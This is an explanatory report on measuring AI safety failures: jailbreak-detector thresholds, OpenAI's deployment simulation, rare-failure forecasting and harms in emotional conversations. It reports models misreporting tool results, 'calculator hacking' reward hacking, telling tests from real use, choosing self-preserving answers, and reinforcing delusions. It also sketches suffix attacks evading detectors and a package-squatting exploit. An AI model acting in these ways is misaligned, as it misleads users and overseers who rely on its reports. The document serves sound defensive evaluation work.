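A detector of this kind produces a score, and its developer chooses the cut-off, usually so that a fixed share of harmless prompts exceeds it. The cut-off therefore depends on which harmless prompts the developer uses. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus a windowed perplexity filter, on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each cut-off to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same cut-offs to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two public collections of messages from real chatbot users.

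One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. The cut-offs came from only 200 Dolly prompts, so some deviation was likely due to chance. But when Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's cut-off using the same number of ToxicChat prompts, the false positive rate was lower, so the choice of prompts mattered more than their number.

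Setting the cut-offs on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate close to the intended level, but the detectors then missed many attacks. The table shows the lowest and highest of the four models' detection rates, each averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak.

| Detector | What it examines | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Which reference prompts are nearest at each layer | 12.5–36.9% | 55.4–74.2% |
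| GradSafe | How the prompt would change the model's weights in training | 17.8–22.0% | 35.0–69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | Activations related to refusal | 0.8–26.8% | 8.5–52.9% |
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of activations | 18.8–41.6% | 40.3–70.5% |
| Windowed perplexity | Improbable text | 8.5–17.1% | 12.1–25.2% |

The rows do not rank the detectors fairly, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect and, on three of the models, GradSafe as well. All the figures also come from published jailbreaks that nobody had altered to evade these detectors.

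The averages hide large differences between attacks. On Llama 2, MTK scored one kind of suffix attack higher than a random harmless prompt about 94% of the time, yet it caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a target false positive rate of 5%. Most of them scored just below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off slightly would have caught them all, while raising the actual false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. Perplexity caught all of these attacks on three of the four models, even at a target rate of 1%.

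The suffix seems to have kept MTK from detecting the request. When Tehabsim and colleagues used 850 different harmful requests in the same kind of attack, MTK detected 11.2% of them with the suffix and 93.5% without it. A prompt can therefore be extremely improbable as text without being flagged by a detector that examines activations. Checking both text probability and activations would catch more attacks, but each check would add its own false alarms.

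MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of 1,600 harmless and malicious examples, so another remedy for a missed attack is to add examples of it. On Llama 3, this raised detection of the suffix attack from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of both the suffix attack and the others, whose average fell from 47.2% to less than 14%.

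### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. In a million prompts there are 100 attacks, of which the filter catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. The probability that a flagged prompt is an attack is

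$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.009$$

or about 0.9%. For half the alarms to be correct, with the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000.

This matters for published results because many test sets contain as many attacks as harmless inputs. The LLaVA detector caught 94.1% of attacks and flagged 10.1% of harmless inputs, so about 90% of its alarms on such a set would be correct. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.09% of its alarms would be correct.

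A second detector helps if its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose a service passes flagged prompts to another detector that has the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, and errs independently of the first. It would flag 81 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts, so roughly 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two detectors that both look for unusual inputs would probably do worse, because the same strange but harmless prompts would trigger both.

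### Judging the subject instead of the form

A content classifier is a natural choice for the second check because it detects harmful subjects rather than unusual inputs. An error log or a question about a medical scan may be unlike anything in its training data and still have nothing to do with weapons or malware. Its false alarms should instead involve harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as one from a student about the history of chemical warfare. It can also check the model's answer, which contains harmful material if a jailbreak has succeeded, whether the prompt was gibberish, a poem or a plain question.

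Published results show that content classifiers also miss many fluent jailbreaks. In one comparison, Farzam and colleagues report results for LlamaGuard, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on jailbreaks that a second language model had revised until they worked. LlamaGuard was 60% accurate with Llama 3 as the target model, 74% with Mistral and 75% with Vicuna. Judging by the other scores in the comparison, its test set contained only attacks, so these figures are detection rates and don't show how many harmless prompts LlamaGuard would reject. The framing detector was 92% to 97% accurate with the same target models, but its scores suggest that its test included harmless prompts, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

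Classifying answers is also error-prone. The automatic judges in Tan and colleagues' study of comic-strip jailbreaks do much the same job as a content classifier, and they often flagged harmless answers and missed harmful ones. The study focused on sensitive subjects, where mistakes are most likely, so the false positive rate on everyday conversations would probably be much lower.

Content classifiers need more computation than detectors that reuse activations the main model has already computed. In the LLaVA experiments, the model took 0.638 seconds to read a prompt, and the slower activation detector added 0.036 seconds, or about 6%. A separate classifier as large as LLaVA would need its own memory and roughly another 0.6 seconds to read the same prompt, and longer if it reasoned before deciding. A service can reduce the average computation by running the classifier only on prompts that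 a faster detector has flagged, but the classifier then can't catch attacks that the faster detector misses.

A content classifier must also withstand attackers who know about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of these defences.

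## Failures in ordinary use without an attacker

To estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, a developer has to sample inputs from the system's own traffic. A filter that rejects out-of-distribution inputs can do little about the failures in that sample, because it is supposed to accept ordinary traffic.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has begun to make such estimates before it releases a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that people had held with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then used GPT-5 Thinking to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If D_Y is the distribution of conversation openings from the older model Y, the forecast for the new model X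 and misbehaviour c is

$$r_c(X \to Y) = P_{h \sim D_Y,\ o \sim X(h)}(o \text{ shows } c)$$

where h is an opening and o is the new model's reply to it. This is an average-case failure probability, with ChatGPT's recent traffic as the natural distribution. After the release, Williams and colleagues ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see how accurate the forecast had been.

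The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, and most of the others cover dishonesty. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as true what its own reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
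| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
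| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The observed rates for all 20 categories add up to about 1,444 per 100,000, so at most about 1.4% of GPT-5.4's replies showed any of them. The simulation was most accurate on misreported tool results, correctly predicting that the rate would roughly triple.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour across three releases and 20 categories. The rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the most common misbehaviour was over 100 times as frequent as the rarest, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two or three can still put the categories in nearly the right order.

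Simply forecasting that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. However, it had the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

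Errors by the automatic grader also make the lowest rates uncertain. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add 10 per 100,000 to every figure in the table, which is more than the observed rate for self-harm. Its error rate for self-harm must therefore be lower, but even a few mistakes per 100,000 would distort a rate that small. The forecast and the later check used the same grader, so they could agree partly because they shared its mistakes.

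### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. OpenAI describes this as a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the developer wanted. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1 and occurs without an attack. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

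The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate had not changed from GPT-5.2 would have given a closer estimate of 11.0, about a third of the observed rate.

The error came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than from a change in what users asked between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real traffic in the simulated environment. If such a change had caused the error, the simulated rate should then have matched the observed one, but most of the largest errors remained, including this one. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

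Natural prompts are not enough to reproduce a natural failure that also depends on tools. This is a bigger problem for coding agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in a session and change files as they go. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, with another language model simulating the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions to pick out the real one chose wrong only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

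The simulation was better at finding calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have found it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Why prompts chosen for past failures mislead

OpenAI also tests new models on Challenging Prompts, real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times (92%) and the Challenging Prompts did so 7 times (54%).

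Three of the six misses came from extremism, where none of the models failed on any of the selected prompts. The test therefore predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose about 18-fold, fell by more than half and then rose more than fivefold. All these rates were below 5 per 100,000, so a few cases could produce large ratios.

Tests on selected prompts can get the direction of change wrong. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on the selected prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The tests can also give poor forecasts of actual rates. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the selected prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

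As with ImageNet-A, a model can improve on a fixed set of past failures without becoming more reliable on other inputs. The test also does not weight each kind of prompt by how common it is.

The simulation was more accurate than the Challenging Prompts on the rates themselves in six of nine categories for GPT-5.4. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

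Conventional tests can also look artificial to a model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests of coding, mathematics and misbehaviour, the figure was at least 98.9%. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with a user.

### Which users the figures leave out

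Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies' programs send requests. The rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic, and a model used mainly to summarize contracts or read error logs may fail at quite different rates.

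Someone testing jailbreaks at scale would have good reasons to use the API or opt out of data use, so the sample may contain a smaller share of attackers than OpenAI's traffic as a whole. It still contains some, and the published rates do not separate them from other users. A reply that helps with violent wrongdoing counts the same whether the prompt was a jailbreak or a novelist's badly worded question.

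The rates for these categories also depend on which replies are counted. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, but most of those replies were to messages about something else. If one message in 1,000 had asked for such help, the model would have given it for about 16% of those requests.

Researchers outside a company can use public conversations to make rougher estimates of how often a model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for a single comparison.

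### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says the simulation can't measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. At a large service, even failures that rare can occur many times a day.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. An ordinary test records only whether each query produced a failure, so a query that fails once in 1,000 attempts usually looks the same as one that fails once in a billion. They instead estimated every query's elicitation probability p and converted it to a score:

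$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They then looked at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed the shape called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above s is close to a straight line when s is large:

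$$\log P(\psi > s) \approx a s + b$$

Here a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds is found by setting the left side to log(1/n), which gives

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

where Q_p(n) is the same threshold expressed as an elicitation probability. It serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries. The constants a and b come from a line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test.

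Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. −log p is 13.8 at the first point and 9.2 at the second, so a tenfold increase in n has divided it by 1.5. If this trend continues, −log p will be 6.1 for the worst of 10,000 queries, 4.1 for the worst of 100,000 and 2.7 for the worst of a million, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.2%, 1.7% and 6.5%. A deployment a thousand times larger than the test should therefore include a query on which the model fails about once in 15 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

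Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give one fixed harmful answer to each query, because this takes far less computation than sampling thousands of replies. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

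The Gumbel method's forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. However, 72% of them were within a factor of ten, so the average probably reflects some very large misses. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too optimistic 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The difference was greater for forecasts of how many queries would exceed a fixed elicitation probability, where the Gumbel method was wrong by a factor of about six or seven and the simpler method by a factor of at least 2,000.

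In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword for the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether any query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

These queries were meant to obtain dangerous instructions, so they resemble the work of an attacker who does not adapt. In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues used Claude to write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then measured how often each set made Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do in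 a real job.

All the forecasts also depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens if users change their behaviour or attackers adjust to the model. The largest deployments they checked were about a thousand times the size of the test, and going from a thousand test queries to a day's traffic is a much larger increase.

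Searching for failures directly avoids the extrapolation but doesn't measure how often they occur. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, warn that optimized searches often find inputs no user would type. As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest that the developer replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correct for the oversampling. If the sample contained 50 times the usual share of emotional conversations, each failure among them would count as one fiftieth of a failure.

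To repair a rare failure, a developer also needs realistic examples of it, which are hard to find. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways to generate probable transcripts that contain a chosen behaviour. No earlier training method did better than sampling ordinary transcripts, keeping those with the behaviour, and training a model to produce more like them. If the behaviour occurs once in a million transcripts, this approach takes about a million samples to find each initial example.

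### The same model with different prompts

A model's failure rate depends on the prompts used to measure it as well as on the model, as results on runaway answers show. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often models produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens. They built each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers, converting these into 40 points in the space where a small language model represents its tokens, and choosing the token nearest to each point. This procedure does not require the tokens to form a sentence.

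Nemotron Nano 9B produced runaway answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own token space, but to 0.93% of prompts built from the token space of a different model, Qwen3-0.6B. Across models given the same Qwen prompts, the rate ranged from about 0.03% to 100%. The probability of failure therefore depends on both the model and the input distribution.

Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities should not be read "as estimates of deployment prevalence". Almost nobody sends 40 tokens chosen this way. A fixed artificial distribution is useful for comparing models, but a model that does well on it could still do badly on the messages people write.

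Their method for measuring small probabilities could work with other distributions too, if one can make small random changes to the inputs. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It then alters these at random to obtain 900 more prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the 100, and repeats the selection. If it makes k selections before many answers reach the target length, and a share q of the last 1,000 reach it, the estimate is

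$$\hat{p} = 0.1^k \times q$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the method made three selections, with cut-offs of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. The reported probability of an answer of 20,000 tokens or more was 0.000335, which implies that about a third of the final prompts led to answers that long. The whole estimate took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such answer. The method agreed well with direct sampling in four comparisons, but Eshra and colleagues make no claim about its accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

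The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the last stage of the search, it blocked only about 30%, because the selection had favoured prompts that passed, even though the search was given no explicit information about the filter.

### Long and emotional conversations

Some of the best-documented failures in real use develop when people discuss their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values.

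The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, Claude emphatically confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or users' claims to a grand spiritual identity. In others, it called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" when it knew them only from the user's account. One group of users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and seemed to send them almost unchanged. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

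These figures measure potential rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues did find some cases of actual harm, including users who acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed and users who regretted sending messages it had written. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than overall.

OpenAI measured similar problems per reply rather than per conversation, and reported a rate of 5.2 per 100,000 replies for reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. If conversations averaged ten replies, and none had more than one bad reply, that would be 52 per 100,000 conversations. OpenAI also counted replies that a grader judged to be failures, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that could lead to harm. Because of these differences, we can't tell which company's models are safer,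 even though OpenAI's figures look lower.

The simulation predicted that emotional dependence would fall slightly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the rate rose two and a half times, to 32.1 per 100,000 replies. The method replaces only one reply, so the earlier part of the conversation still has the older model's tone. If dependence builds up over many replies from the same model, a single reply might not reveal it. However, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, so there may be another cause.

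Models can also change during a conversation for reasons that have little to do with how any one message is worded. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles its activity when it behaves as a normal assistant. Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, held 100 conversations on each of four types of topic, with GPT-5 playing the user. It stayed close to its usual assistant character in conversations about coding and writing. It moved well away from that character when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI, although nobody was trying to jailbreak it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

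These experiments don't show how often a model's character drifts with real users, and drift is not in itself harmful. A model that becomes less formal while discussing a bereavement may be doing what the user wants. But the results suggest that single-message tests will miss some failures.

User ratings may make such failures harder to remove. Conversations with at least a moderate potential for the harms that Sharma and colleagues studied received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A preference model, which scores answers during training, also sometimes gave the more harmful answer a higher score, though it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of rated conversations that were potentially harmful rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

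### When an ordinary failure is exploitable

A failure is exploitable if someone can find it, repeat it and gain from it, but a failure can be harmful without meeting any of these conditions. For example, a chatbot can harm a frightened person by confirming their belief that the neighbours are spying on them, though normally no one else has arranged this or profits from it. The remedy is to change how the model treats vulnerable people, because defences against attackers would not help this user.

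An attacker can often find a failure easily if it occurs in ordinary use, because attackers can send ordinary messages too. If the failure occurs in 30 of every 100,000 replies, someone sending messages drawn at random from ordinary use would need about 3,300 on average to see one case. They would usually need far fewer if they knew which subjects cause it.

An attacker can easily repeat the failure only if the risk is concentrated in a few openings. If about one opening in 1,600 produced harassment every time, which would roughly match the observed rate, an attacker could save one and reuse it. A developer could check for this by generating 100 new replies to each opening that had led to a failure.

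A low probability doesn't protect against an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings a gain of G when it succeeds, the attack is worthwhile on average when

$$pG > c$$

If each attempt costs one cent, an attacker spends an average of $1,000 to produce a failure with a probability of one in 100,000, and two cents to produce one with a probability of one half. The attacker also has to recognise success, which is easy with a runaway answer but harder with a recipe, because the recipe may be wrong.

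Calculator hacking meets the first two conditions more easily than the third. A user could probably learn which questions trigger it, but would gain little by making a chatbot pretend to search the web. Runaway answers are more useful to an attacker, because the company that runs the model may have to pay for the computation. In tests of GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, about 1.3% of the random prompts produced outputs of at least 20,000 tokens. In nearly all of these, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance and the model returned no text.

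Emotional dependence is harder to classify. A stranger usually can't enter someone else's conversation to exploit it, but a company that runs a companion app might earn more from users who can't stop talking to it. The company might cause this dependence by keeping whichever version of the app held users' attention longest, without sending any strange prompts or intending to make users dependent.

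A third party can also exploit an ordinary failure without sending anything to the victim's model. Suppose a coding assistant often answers a common question by recommending a software package that does not exist. An attacker asks the same question, notes the invented name and publishes malicious software under it. Later, a programmer asks the question and installs the recommended package. The programmer's message is natural, so it contains nothing for an input filter to detect.
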